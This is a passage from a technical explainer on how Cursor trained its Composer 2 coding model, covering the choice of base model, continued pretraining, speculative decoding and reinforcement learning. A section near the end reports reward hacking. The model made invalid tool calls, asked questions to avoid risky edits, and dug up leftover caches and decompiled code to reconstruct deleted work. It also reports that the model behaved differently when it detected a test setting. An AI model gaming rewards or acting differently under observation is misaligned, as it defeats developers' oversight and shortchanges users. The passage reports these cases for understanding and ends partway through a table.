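Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over two other Chinese models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, citing its strong overall results and its efficiency on Cursor's own systems. The results alone did not make the choice obvious, because DeepSeek V3.2 won two of Cursor's three published tests and GLM-5 was the better coding agent at the time. GLM-5 also had a standard MIT license, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026), so choosing it would have spared Cursor the dispute over displaying a name.

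Cursor started from an existing model to save time. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that customers would have waited a very long time if Cursor had first learned to pretrain a model, then to continue pretraining, and only then to run RL. Cursor instead began with RL for Composer 1, then added continued pretraining for Composer 2.

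### Three candidates and three tests

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives these results for the candidates:

| Model | FreshBench (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |

FreshBench is a set of factual questions about programming. Cursor searched the work of earlier Composer models for moments when the model had to search the web or read the source code of a library (a package of ready-made code for use in other programs) before it could continue, and turned these moments into questions. An agent with web access then checked the answers. A model that can answer without a lookup saves time and tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 may have scored low partly because it descends from a model released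 in December 2024, and libraries change constantly.

State tracking tests whether a model can follow a long series of edits. Cursor based its test on LoCoDiff, a public benchmark in which the model sees the history of changes to a file and has to reproduce the file's current contents. Cursor built its version from its private codebase and scored each answer by its distance in characters from the correct file, because a pass-or-fail score would treat one wrong character as a complete failure.

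Negative log-likelihood measures how well a model predicts text. Cursor again used its private codebase, which no outside developer should have had as training data. It joined the files in alphabetical order and ran each model over them. At every position, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next, and the measure adds −ln p to the total, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls.

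Suppose the code contains the line `return total / count`, and each of its four parts is one token. The table shows invented probabilities for a model before and after some training on code.

| Actual token | p before | −ln p before | p after | −ln p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| `total` | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| `/` | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| `count` | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
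| Sum | | 4.16 | | 2.77 |

The sum is the negative log-likelihood. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the cross-entropy loss, which falls here from 1.04 to 0.69. Perplexity is the same quantity on a more intuitive scale:

perplexity = e^(cross-entropy loss)

Perplexity falls from about 2.8 to 2. At a perplexity of 2, the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

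Cursor called its test "codebase perplexity" but reported each model's total loss on the code rather than the average per token. The total is fairer for comparing models with different tokenizers, because a model that splits the same code into fewer tokens has a higher average loss even if it predicts the code equally well. Kimi K2.5's total was about 18 percent higher than DeepSeek V3.2's, and GLM-5's was about 2 percent higher than Kimi K2.5's.

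### Why Kimi K2.5 won

Kimi K2.5 beat GLM-5 on all three tests, so on this evidence Cursor had good reason to prefer it. The choice over DeepSeek V3.2 is harder to explain. K2.5 led by 14 points on FreshBench, but that test measures knowledge of libraries, which Cassano said continued pretraining teaches.

On 20 March, Aman Sanger, the Cursor founder who had apologized for not naming the base, wrote that Cursor had evaluated many base models "on perplexity-based evals" and that Kimi K2.5 "proved to be the strongest". But in the comparison that Cursor published days later, DeepSeek V3.2 was clearly ahead on the only perplexity-based test. Sanger may have meant other tests, which Cursor has not published.

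When Cursor compared the candidates, it deliberately ignored coding agent benchmarks, which would have favored GLM-5. In Cursor's own harness, GLM-5 scored 42.7 percent on CursorBench, its private benchmark, and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 percent. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, GLM-5 led by 59.6 to 47.3. Cursor argued that RL changes these abilities so much that earlier scores are a poor predictor of the final model's performance. This is plausible, and *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) similarly warns that a model with better scores before RL does not always end up better after it.

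But it's not clear that Cursor's tests predict the final result any better. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) tried similar measures, including LoCoDiff and the prediction of unseen code, on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Scores improved with extra training on code, but they did not track the models' later performance as agents closely enough to guide decisions. This is a reason for caution about Cursor's tests, but it doesn't show that they fail, because the NVIDIA researchers compared variants of their own models after fine-tuning, whereas Cursor compared different companies' models before RL.

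They also found that the prediction test separated strong models from weak ones more clearly when they placed files that depend on each other side by side instead of in alphabetical order, which is the order Cursor used.

A model can do poorly on the state tracking test and still do well on CursorBench. Cursor ran the state tracking test on several finished models for comparison, and GPT-5.4 scored 103, worse than all three candidates. Yet GPT-5.4 had the highest CursorBench score of any model in Cursor's report.

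Efficiency may have decided the choice, since the tests did not. Cursor wrote that it considered Kimi K2.5's "efficiency in our infrastructure" but gave no figures. K2.5 may have had an advantage because it uses 32 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for the DeepSeek V3 family and 40 billion for GLM-5, so it needs roughly 14 to 20 percent less computation per token for most of its layers. That reduction applies to every RL rollout and every customer request. K2.5 has the most parameters in total, but Moonshot released it in a compact number format, so its files are smaller than GLM-5's.

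In their favor, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 both use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, thinks GLM-5's developer adopted it to reduce the cost of processing long inputs, which coding agents routinely produce.

Timing could also have affected the choice. GLM-5 came out on about 11 February 2026, roughly two weeks after Kimi K2.5 and five weeks before Composer 2. Cursor says it made the comparison before training. If the comparison included GLM-5, Cursor had at most about five weeks for all the continued pretraining and RL, unless it had early access to GLM-5. Or it may have begun work on K2.5 and added GLM-5 to the comparison later.

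### The American alternatives

All three candidates in the published comparison were Chinese models. Cursor said it evaluated "several" models, so it may have tested others, but no American open-weight model of early 2026 was as strong as these three.

The best-known American option was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. The newsletter Understanding AI called it "almost certainly the most capable American open model" of its time. By March 2026 it was far behind Kimi K2.5. It scored 33 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). GLM-5 had scored 50 in February, slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5.

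NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super scored higher, at 36, but it came out on 11 March, eight days before Composer 2, too late for Cursor to use. It was also much weaker at coding than Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of real software issues in several programming languages, LLM Stats lists 45.8 percent for Nemotron 3 Super and 30.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 percent in Cursor's harness and 73.0 percent in Moonshot's own tests. Differences between the harnesses are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

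Arcee AI, an American startup, released Trinity Large in the same week as Kimi K2.5. It has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active per token, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that it was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens. It was the closest American model to K2.5 in size, but Raschka found that its base version performed practically the same as that of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model from the previous summer. Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* (2025) reported that other American developers, including IBM with Granite and the Allen Institute for AI with OLMo, had released open models in late 2025. Those models were smaller than Trinity Large.

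Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, attributed Cursor's choice to the age of American open models. He calculated that the leading ones were eight months old on average, compared with seven weeks for the Chinese ones, and noted that Meta, once the main American supplier of such models, had switched to closed development in 2025. Age was part of the problem with gpt-oss-120b, but it does not explain why Cursor would pass over Trinity Large, which was as new as Kimi K2.5, or why Nemotron 3 Super was weaker despite being newer.

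Size probably mattered more. Kimi K2.5 has about eight times as many parameters as Nemotron 3 Super and two and a half times as many as Trinity Large. Cassano compared a model to a storage drive with limited space, and Cursor wanted to use all of that space for software engineering in its own editor. A larger model is more useful for that purpose, as long as it is cheap to run.

American companies offered more options a few months later. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, had released an open-weight model meant to be customized.

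### Three phases of further training

Cursor continued pretraining the model with the same method Moonshot had used originally, adjusting the parameters in small steps to lower the cross-entropy loss. The training data was mostly code, with some web text, according to Cassano.

The work had three phases:

1. Cursor spent most of the computation on sequences of about 32,000 tokens.
2. It then trained for a shorter time on sequences of about 256,000 tokens.
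3. It finished with a short round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on selected coding tasks.

Cursor kept most sequences short because long ones take more compute per token. In ordinary attention, a model relates each token to all the tokens before it, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the length. A sequence of 32,768 tokens contains about 540 million pairs, while one 8 times as long, with 262,144 tokens, contains about 34 billion, or 64 times as many. Attention therefore takes 8 times as much compute per token in the longer sequence. Other parts of the model use the same compute per token at any length, so the overall difference is smaller but still large.

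A model can learn how a language or library works from short sequences. An agent also has to connect a function with code it read 100,000 tokens earlier, which the model practices on the long sequences. Moonshot had already trained K2.5 on sequences that long, so Cursor's second phase presumably served to preserve the ability and apply it to code. The sequences in this phase were also long enough to cover Composer 2's entire 200,000-token context window.

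SFT trains a model on tasks paired with good responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the developer usually counts only the response tokens toward the loss, so the model learns to carry out requests rather than imitate the people who write them. SFT made the model a better starting point for RL than it was right after training on a large quantity of raw code.

Cassano said that the model learned about libraries, common code patterns and the world in general during this training, but it did not learn to write correct code consistently. Cursor tried to select mostly correct code, but next-token prediction rewards a model for reproducing whatever comes next, including mistakes. Cassano thought that continued pretraining widens the range of things a model might write, and RL then teaches it to prefer the ones that work.

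Cursor has disclosed little about the data. The technical report doesn't give the number of tokens, but Cassano described the amount as "almost sort of pre-training scale". Singhal and colleagues put the equivalent stage in leading coding models, including Composer 2, at hundreds of billions of tokens. That would be a lot of training, but much less than Moonshot's, which used roughly 30 trillion tokens.

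NVIDIA's recipe gives a better idea of what such data can contain. Singhal and colleagues used whole repositories, proposed code changes and the discussions around them, edit histories, and automated build logs. A tenth of their mixture was recorded sessions of agents working on tasks, and in an early experiment this small share produced most of the improvement. Cursor has not said whether its mixture included agent sessions, so it's hard to tell how similar the two recipes are.

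### Does better prediction make a better agent?

Cursor measured the loss on its own codebase throughout the run and found that it fell "log-linearly", meaning that each doubling of the training lowered it by about the same amount. Each further improvement of that size therefore took twice as much training as the last. The training was worthwhile only if better prediction also made Composer 2 a better agent after RL.

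Cursor tested this on a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them per token. It made three versions of the model with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each version then went through SFT on the same kind of small dataset, followed by an identical RL run. Cursor compared each version's loss after SFT with its reward after a fixed number of RL steps and found that versions with lower loss earned higher rewards.

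Rush summarized the result as "better base knowledge reliably translating into a better agent". "Reliably" is too strong for an experiment with three data points. If the amount of pretraining had no effect, the three rewards would still fall in this order by chance one time in six. The model was also about 35 times smaller than Kimi K2.5. Cursor compared rewards at only one point in the RL run, so it is unclear whether the advantage would grow or shrink with more RL.

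Even if the relationship holds, it may apply only when comparing different amounts of training on one model. Cursor did not choose its base model by loss alone, or it would have chosen DeepSeek V3.2.

Later research gives the general idea some support. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss consistently performed better after RL. The relationship became more regular with more RL, which suggests that Cursor's result was not just an effect of stopping early. Pretraining loss predicted performance less well after SFT but before RL. This could be one reason Singhal and colleagues, who judged their models after SFT, found similar measures unreliable.

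The evidence that an extra stage of training helps is stronger than the evidence that loss predicts how much it helps. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), a Moonshot project on coding agents, trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 50 billion, 100 billion and about 150 billion tokens. The model's results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, improved with each increase. Singhal and colleagues compared models with and without the extra stage after identical SFT. For a 30-billion-parameter model, 500 billion extra tokens raised the score on SWE-bench Multilingual from 55.8 to 62.8 percent. A 120-billion-parameter model gained less on SWE-bench Verified, from 72.9 to 74.3 percent after 280 billion tokens.

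These comparisons do not show whether Cursor would have done better to use the same computation for more RL. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested that question in controlled experiments on small models with a fixed training budget. Combining extra training with RL outperformed RL alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest unfamiliar problems. The experiments used reasoning problems rather than work on a codebase, but they support Cursor's decision to divide its effort between the two.

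### Extra layers for faster output

Cursor also used this stage to make Composer 2 faster. A language model normally produces one token each time it runs through all its layers. The hardware has to fetch the parameters from memory on every run, and for a large model this often takes longer than the calculations. Checking several tokens in one run therefore takes only a little longer than producing one.

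Speculative decoding takes advantage of this. A small, fast component drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single run. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and discards the rest. For example, the draft after `return` might be `total / length`. If the main model accepts `total` and `/` but replaces `length` with `count`, it has produced three tokens in one run.

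Cursor's drafts come from multi-token prediction (MTP) layers, small extra layers that predict tokens further ahead. Raschka notes that Kimi K2.5, unlike the DeepSeek V3 family, does not use MTP, so Cursor had to train these layers from scratch. In this respect, K2.5 was less convenient than DeepSeek V3.2.

The main model must be able to reject drafts without changing what it would have written on its own. In the standard method, if the draft layers give a token x the probability q(x) and the main model gives it p(x), the main model accepts it with probability

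min(1, p(x) / q(x)).

When the main model rejects a drafted token, it samples a replacement from the tokens to which the draft layers gave too little probability. The final text then has exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had generated every token itself, so a poor draft slows the model down but doesn't make it less accurate.

The overall chance of acceptance is the sum of the smaller of p(x) and q(x) over all possible tokens. Suppose the main model gives `count` a probability of 0.7 and `length` 0.3, while the draft layers give each 0.5. The chance is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. With three drafted tokens and an 80 percent chance for each, the model would produce an average of

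1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ ≈ 2.95

tokens per run. At 60 percent, the average would be about 2.2. Cursor has not published its own figures, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2, a later version of GLM-5, accepts 5.47 tokens at a time, compared with 4.56 for GLM-5.1.

Cursor used self-distillation to train the draft layers to match the main model's probabilities as exactly as possible. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, but here the draft layers and the main model were parts of the same model. Ordinary training would have used only the actual next token as the target, for example `count`. Self-distillation used the main model's probabilities, which might be 0.7 for `count` and 0.3 for `length`, so the draft layers got more information from the same text. Cursor reported that this made the training converge faster.

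Cursor first trained the new draft layers on a copy of the model taken midway through continued pretraining. It then attached them to the main model and trained both together during the long-sequence and SFT phases, so that the draft layers could adapt as the main model's predictions changed.

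## How did reinforcement learning teach the model to finish long coding tasks?

After continued pretraining, the model could predict code well but did not yet write correct code consistently. Reinforcement learning was meant to correct this by making the actions in the model's better attempts more likely. To deal with length, Cursor also trained the model to summarize its own work whenever its context filled up, and applied a penalty that grew with the length of an attempt, but at a slowing rate.

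### One training step

Suppose the task is to add a dark mode toggle to a settings page. A training step covers many tasks at once, and for each of them it goes like this:

1. Cursor samples the task from a collection that reflects the most common uses of its product.
2. The model attempts it several times, each time with a fresh copy of the codebase. The attempts differ because the model samples its tokens at random, and together they form a group of rollouts.
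3. Cursor scores the result of each rollout with a reward, R.
4. The training program compares the rewards within the group and updates the model's parameters.

According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor used a fixed group size and never trained on the same prompt twice. Cursor has not published that size, though Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks mentioned 16 and 128 attempts as examples on Sequoia Capital's podcast. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal in that interview. Dzhulgakov said that, in general, a reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code compiles, or from another language model acting as a judge.

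The update follows a policy gradient. "Policy" is the RL term for the distribution π from which the model samples its actions. The aim is to raise the average reward J, and the formula for the direction in which to change the parameters θ is

∇J(θ) = E[ A · Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ | everything before oₜ) ].

Here oₜ is the t-th token the model generated, and ∇ log π(oₜ | …) is the change in the parameters that raises the probability of that token fastest. E means the average over tasks and rollouts. The advantage, A, scales the change, so the update makes the rollout's tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative.

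Cursor calculates the advantage by comparing a rollout with the others in its group of G:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G).

If two of eight attempts at the toggle succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting that mean gives each success an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If six succeed, each success gets +0.25 and each failure −0.75, so the rarer result always has the stronger effect per attempt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting a baseline of this kind leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. It only makes the individual updates less noisy.

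The model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same reward, because every advantage is zero. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, the chance of this happening in a group of G rollouts is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that for eight rollouts, this chance is 43 percent when p is 0.1 and 66 percent when p is 0.05. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a later Moonshot model of the same size as K2.5, and gave partial credit for each requirement a rollout met, so that rollouts in a group could still get different rewards even if they all failed.

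The same thing happens with tasks that have become too easy. Later in training, Cursor sampled harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by simple signs such as the number of turns and the amount of thinking in the model's rollouts.

### Two terms that Cursor left out

Cursor's method is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. The original GRPO contains two further divisions. It divides each rollout's contribution by the number of tokens in the rollout, and it divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

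Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G).

Liu and colleagues argued that both divisions bias training, and they called the version without them "Dr. GRPO", short for "GRPO Done Right". Cursor also left out both divisions.

Dividing by length makes the model drift toward long answers when it is wrong, because it penalizes each token of a long failure less. Suppose two failures both have an advantage of −0.5, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000. After the division, the update pushes down each token of the short failure with a weight of 0.0005 and each token of the long one with a weight of 0.00005. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones instead.

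Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with both methods. Under GRPO, the answers kept getting longer even after reward gains had slowed. Without the two divisions, the incorrect answers were much shorter. They also found the length division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older RL method whose formula does not contain it. The experiment used a small model and short problems, but the bias could be larger in a coding agent, whose rollouts can range from a few actions to hundreds.

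Cursor had a more specific reason to drop the standard deviation. Even when every rollout in a group is correct, the rewards may differ slightly, for example because one rollout took longer or wrote a clumsier message. If seven of eight correct rollouts get 1.00 and the eighth gets 0.99, the mean is 0.99875 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033. The table compares this group with one in which four rollouts succeed and four fail.

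| Group | Rollout | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 1.00, one at 0.99 | The one at 0.99 | −0.00875 | −2.65 |
| Seven at 1.00, one at 0.99 | Each at 1.00 | +0.00125 | +0.38 |
| Four at 1, four at 0 | Each failure | −0.5 | −1 |
| Four at 1, four at 0 | Each success | +0.5 | +1 |

With division by the standard deviation, the update discourages a correct but slightly untidy rollout 2.65 times as strongly as a complete failure. Without it, the update discourages the failure 57 times as strongly as the untidy rollout. The size of the reward gap doesn't affect the normalized advantage, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. If the eighth rollout had received 0.9999, its advantage would still be −2.65.

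This problem matters for Cursor because it adds rewards for style and speed to the reward for correct code. When the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, the problem hardly exists, since a group of eight successes has no differences to magnify, and GRPO and Dr. GRPO are closer. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports a simulation with 6,000 prompts and groups of eight, in which 17.0 percent of GRPO's total update came from prompts that the model almost always or almost never solved, against 14.3 percent for Dr. GRPO. The extra weight also makes GRPO move relatively faster on the hardest prompts. Cursor gave up some of this advantage to keep small differences in style or speed from outweighing correctness.

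### Keeping the model from drifting too far

Repeated updates can carry a model a long way from the one that Cursor started with. Cursor limited this with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ:

KL(q ‖ p) = E[−log r], with r = p(x) / q(x),

where the samples x come from q. Usually q is the model in training and p is an earlier version of it, but the technical report does not specify which version Cursor used.

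Liu and colleagues left this penalty out. They reasoned that it protects against errors in a learned reward model, which is accurate only for the kind of answers it was trained on, and that it is unnecessary when a fixed rule checks the answers. Cursor also rewards style and communication, which no simple rule can check, so it had more reason to keep the penalty.

The exact divergence would require a sum over every possible rollout, so developers estimate it from samples. Two common estimators are

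k₁ = −log r and k₃ = (r − 1) − log r.

k₁ and k₃ both give the right value on average. Many open-source programs use k₃ because it is never negative and varies less when the two distributions are close. But when the distributions are far apart, the r − 1 term in k₃ grows very quickly. At r = 2, k₃ is only 0.31, but at r = 100 it is 94.4, while k₁ is −4.6.

For example, suppose the model in training gives token A a probability of 0.999 and token B 0.001, while the earlier version gave them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is about 0.100. Most batches of a hundred samples contain no B, and in those batches k₁ averages 0.104 and k₃ only 0.005. When a batch contains one B, the k₃ average jumps to about 0.95, while the k₁ average falls to 0.057, a much smaller error. Cursor chose k₁ for this reason.

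According to *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, which Cursor cites for the behavior of k₃, the plain estimator that Cursor chose also has high variance and can be negative, although a true divergence never is.

The effect of the k₁ estimate also depends on where it is applied. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), subtracting k₁ from the reward gives the correct gradient on average, but adding it directly to the training loss has the same average effect as no penalty. Cursor has not published which method it used, and anyone trying to reproduce the training would need to know.

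### Training the model to summarize its own work

Composer 2 has a context window of 200,000 tokens, but Cassano said that Cursor extended its rollouts to millions of tokens during RL. Self-summarization, which Cursor had introduced with Composer 1.5, made this possible. Cassano and Rush described the method in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, published on Cursor's blog on 17 March 2026, two days before Composer 2's release.

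The model works on a task until its context reaches a fixed length. The harness then inserts a short request for a summary. The model can think before writing the summary, then continues from a new, much shorter context. This context contains the summary and a few details about the job's state, such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries. On a hard task, the cycle repeats several times.

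Cursor made the summaries part of the rollout during RL, whereas other coding agents usually rely on detailed instructions that tell a model what to keep. A rollout with two summaries has five parts: work, summary, work, summary, work. Cursor scores only the final result, calculates one advantage, and applies it to every token the model wrote in all five parts. If a summary leaves out an important fact, the work after it is more likely to fail and the rollout is more likely to score below its group's average, in which case the update makes that kind of summary less likely. The model also practices using its summaries, because the later parts of the rollout depend on them.

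Cassano and Rush compared self-summarization with a carefully tuned conventional method on hard software tasks. The conventional prompt was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and its summaries averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries were about 1,000 tokens long. Cassano and Rush triggered the summaries at 80,000 tokens in one test and at 40,000 in the other. In both, they reported that self-summarization halved the error caused by compression. They did not define this error, but it is presumably the loss in CursorBench score compared with an uncompressed run. Cursor also designed the conventional method, so the exact figure deserves some caution, though the reduction in tokens is easier to accept.

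Cursor's main example is a task from Terminal-Bench called make-doom-for-mips. The agent receives the source code of the 1993 video game Doom and a JavaScript program, `vm.js`, that simulates a MIPS processor, a type of chip with its own instruction set. It has to compile the game to run in the simulator and save each frame as an image. An early research version of Composer solved the task in 170 turns, and along the way it condensed more than 100,000 tokens into a summary of about 1,000.

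The summary that Cassano and Rush published comes from the middle of the job, when the program still didn't work. It records the goal, the location of every important file, and errors that the model had already fixed. It also explains that the model had written its own small replacement for the standard C library because the simulator numbers its system calls differently from real MIPS Linux. The remaining problem was that no image had appeared, and the program had ended up in its `abort` routine after about 627 million instructions. The first suggestion for the next stage was to find out what was calling `abort`. Without the note about system calls, the model could easily have gone back to the standard library and failed in the same way as before.

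The summary also records that the model had changed how the simulator handled memory. Cassano and Rush count the solution as correct but do not discuss whether it still depended on that change. They also give no success rate, so the example shows that an agent can finish such a task using summaries, but not how often it does.

Because one reward applies to the whole rollout, training makes a good summary less likely if the model makes an unrelated mistake 50 actions later, and a poor one more likely if the model recovers by luck. These errors tend to cancel out over many rollouts, but Cassano said the problem, known as credit assignment, gets harder as rollouts get longer. He said Cursor used "a bunch of tricks" to address it but did not describe them.

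In a rollout with hundreds of tool calls, one mistaken call barely affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a call to a tool that does not exist. To correct such errors without relying on the final reward alone, Cursor trained its next model, Composer 2.5, with hints. It inserted a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and recomputed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to match those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

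Some developers leave out rollouts that exceed the maximum length when they calculate the update. Cursor saw no benefit from this in small-scale tests and kept them in. Self-summarization made such rollouts uncommon anyway.

### A penalty for taking too long

Nothing in the method so far discourages the model from taking forty steps over a change that needs four. A fixed charge for every step would shorten the easy jobs, but it would also punish the long investigations that hard jobs need. Cursor instead subtracted a penalty that rises steeply at first and then flattens out:

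C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)).

The input x is a weighted sum of the rollout's thinking, tool-call, tool-output and final-message tokens, plus its numbers of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q set the curvature. Cursor has not published the weights or the constants, but with the illustrative values k = 1 and q = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The slope of the curve, (1 + kx)^(−q), is the added penalty per unit of extra effort.

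| Effort x | Penalty C(x) | Cost of one more unit at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 6 | 0.25 |

Going from 3 to 8 units of effort adds 2 to the penalty, while going from 15 to 20 adds less than 1.2. Cursor designed the penalty this way because users notice an unnecessary step more in a quick job than in one that already takes hundreds of tool calls.

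The penalty has its clearest effect on easy tasks. When every rollout in a group is correct, the rewards differ mainly because of the rollouts' length and style, so the update favors quicker solutions. On hard tasks, where some rollouts fail, the reward for correct code can outweigh the penalty for extra steps if the penalty is small enough. Cursor reports that the model learned to make several tool calls at once, which reduces the number of turns. Reading three files in one turn, for example, gives the model the same information as reading them over three turns.

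### Rewards for good behavior

Cursor added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, because correct code delivered quickly can still be unpleasant to work with. One penalty applied when the model created to-do list items and left them unfinished.

Cursor added some of these rewards during training, when it saw the model develop unwanted habits. For example, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, and at another point it stopped using any tool except the terminal.

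The second habit is easy to understand because shell commands can search, read and edit files, so a model can do most jobs without the specialized tools. Cursor did not explain the first. It may be a side effect of the length penalty, if text inside a file was penalized less than the same text in the model's thinking, but that depends on the penalty's unpublished weights. In both cases, the model could earn its reward for correct code in ways Cursor's customers would not have wanted.

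### When the model games the reward

Reward hacking is when a model scores well in a way that its developer did not intend. Cassano said that the model can sometimes tell that it is in an artificial environment, and that it then behaves differently than it does in production and tries tricks to get a better reward. This is one reason Cursor made its training environments resemble customers' computers so closely.

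Cursor's most detailed examples come from live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interaction, and turns users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then updates the model, checks it against CursorBench and other tests, and releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours. A comparison on Composer 1.5 showed modest improvements. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and waiting time fell by 10.3 percent.

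Live training cannot simply replace simulated training. A customer's request produces only one rollout, so there are no others for the same request to compare it with directly. The model also has to be good before people will use it, and a failed experiment wastes a customer's time.

The first hack that Jackson and colleagues report involved invalid tool calls. Cursor had been discarding any example that contained one. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and the model has a 20 percent chance of success on some task. An attempt with valid calls scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0 because Cursor discards the example. Training therefore made the model more likely to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

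The second problem was harder to spot because it looked like good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model could not lose points for code it had not written, so it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor does want the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward limited questions to those cases, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

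AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) called it notable that this happened in production, with real users, since most documented cases come from simulations. Jackson and colleagues thought live training made hacking more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users are less forgiving than a benchmark. They added that if the reward captures what users want, a higher score means a better model by definition. That is correct, but in both of their examples the reward did not capture what users want. By their own account, they found the excess of questions through Cursor's monitoring, not through user complaints. An edit that stays in the codebase may also contain an undiscovered bug.

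More capable models found more elaborate shortcuts. For Composer 2.5, Cursor created tasks by deleting a feature from a working codebase and asking the model to rewrite it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache from a Python type checker and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor caught these shortcuts with monitoring agents. It has not published similar examples for Composer 2's simulated training, apart from Cassano's general remark.

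### Did the model learn anything new?

RL may have improved the model by enabling it to solve tasks it couldn't before, or by making it more consistent at tasks it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

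The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL was about 9 percent ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The researchers saw the same pattern in code generation. They also found that the original models already gave a high probability to the RL-trained models' answers. They concluded that RL had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve, without extending the range of problems they could solve, and had narrowed that range somewhat.

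Cursor, by contrast, reported that both the average score and the best-of-K score (the best result among K attempts) rose during Composer 2's RL, on a held-out set of tasks and on CursorBench. In its technical report, Cursor took this as a sign that RL was not "merely reweighting a fixed pool of reasoning paths" but was also helping the model reach more correct solutions over repeated attempts. Rush went a little further and wrote that the result suggested the model was learning new solution paths. Cassano was closer to Yue and colleagues on the podcast, describing RL as "sharpening" a distribution that continued pretraining had widened.

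Cursor's curves show that the average rose without lowering best-of-K. They are much weaker evidence that the model gained new abilities, because that conclusion depends heavily on K, which Cursor does not state in its account of the result. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose RL raises p from 2 percent to 50 percent on one task and lowers it from 1 percent to zero on another. The table gives the average over the two tasks.

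| | One attempt | Best of 16 | Best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1.5% | 21% | 96% |
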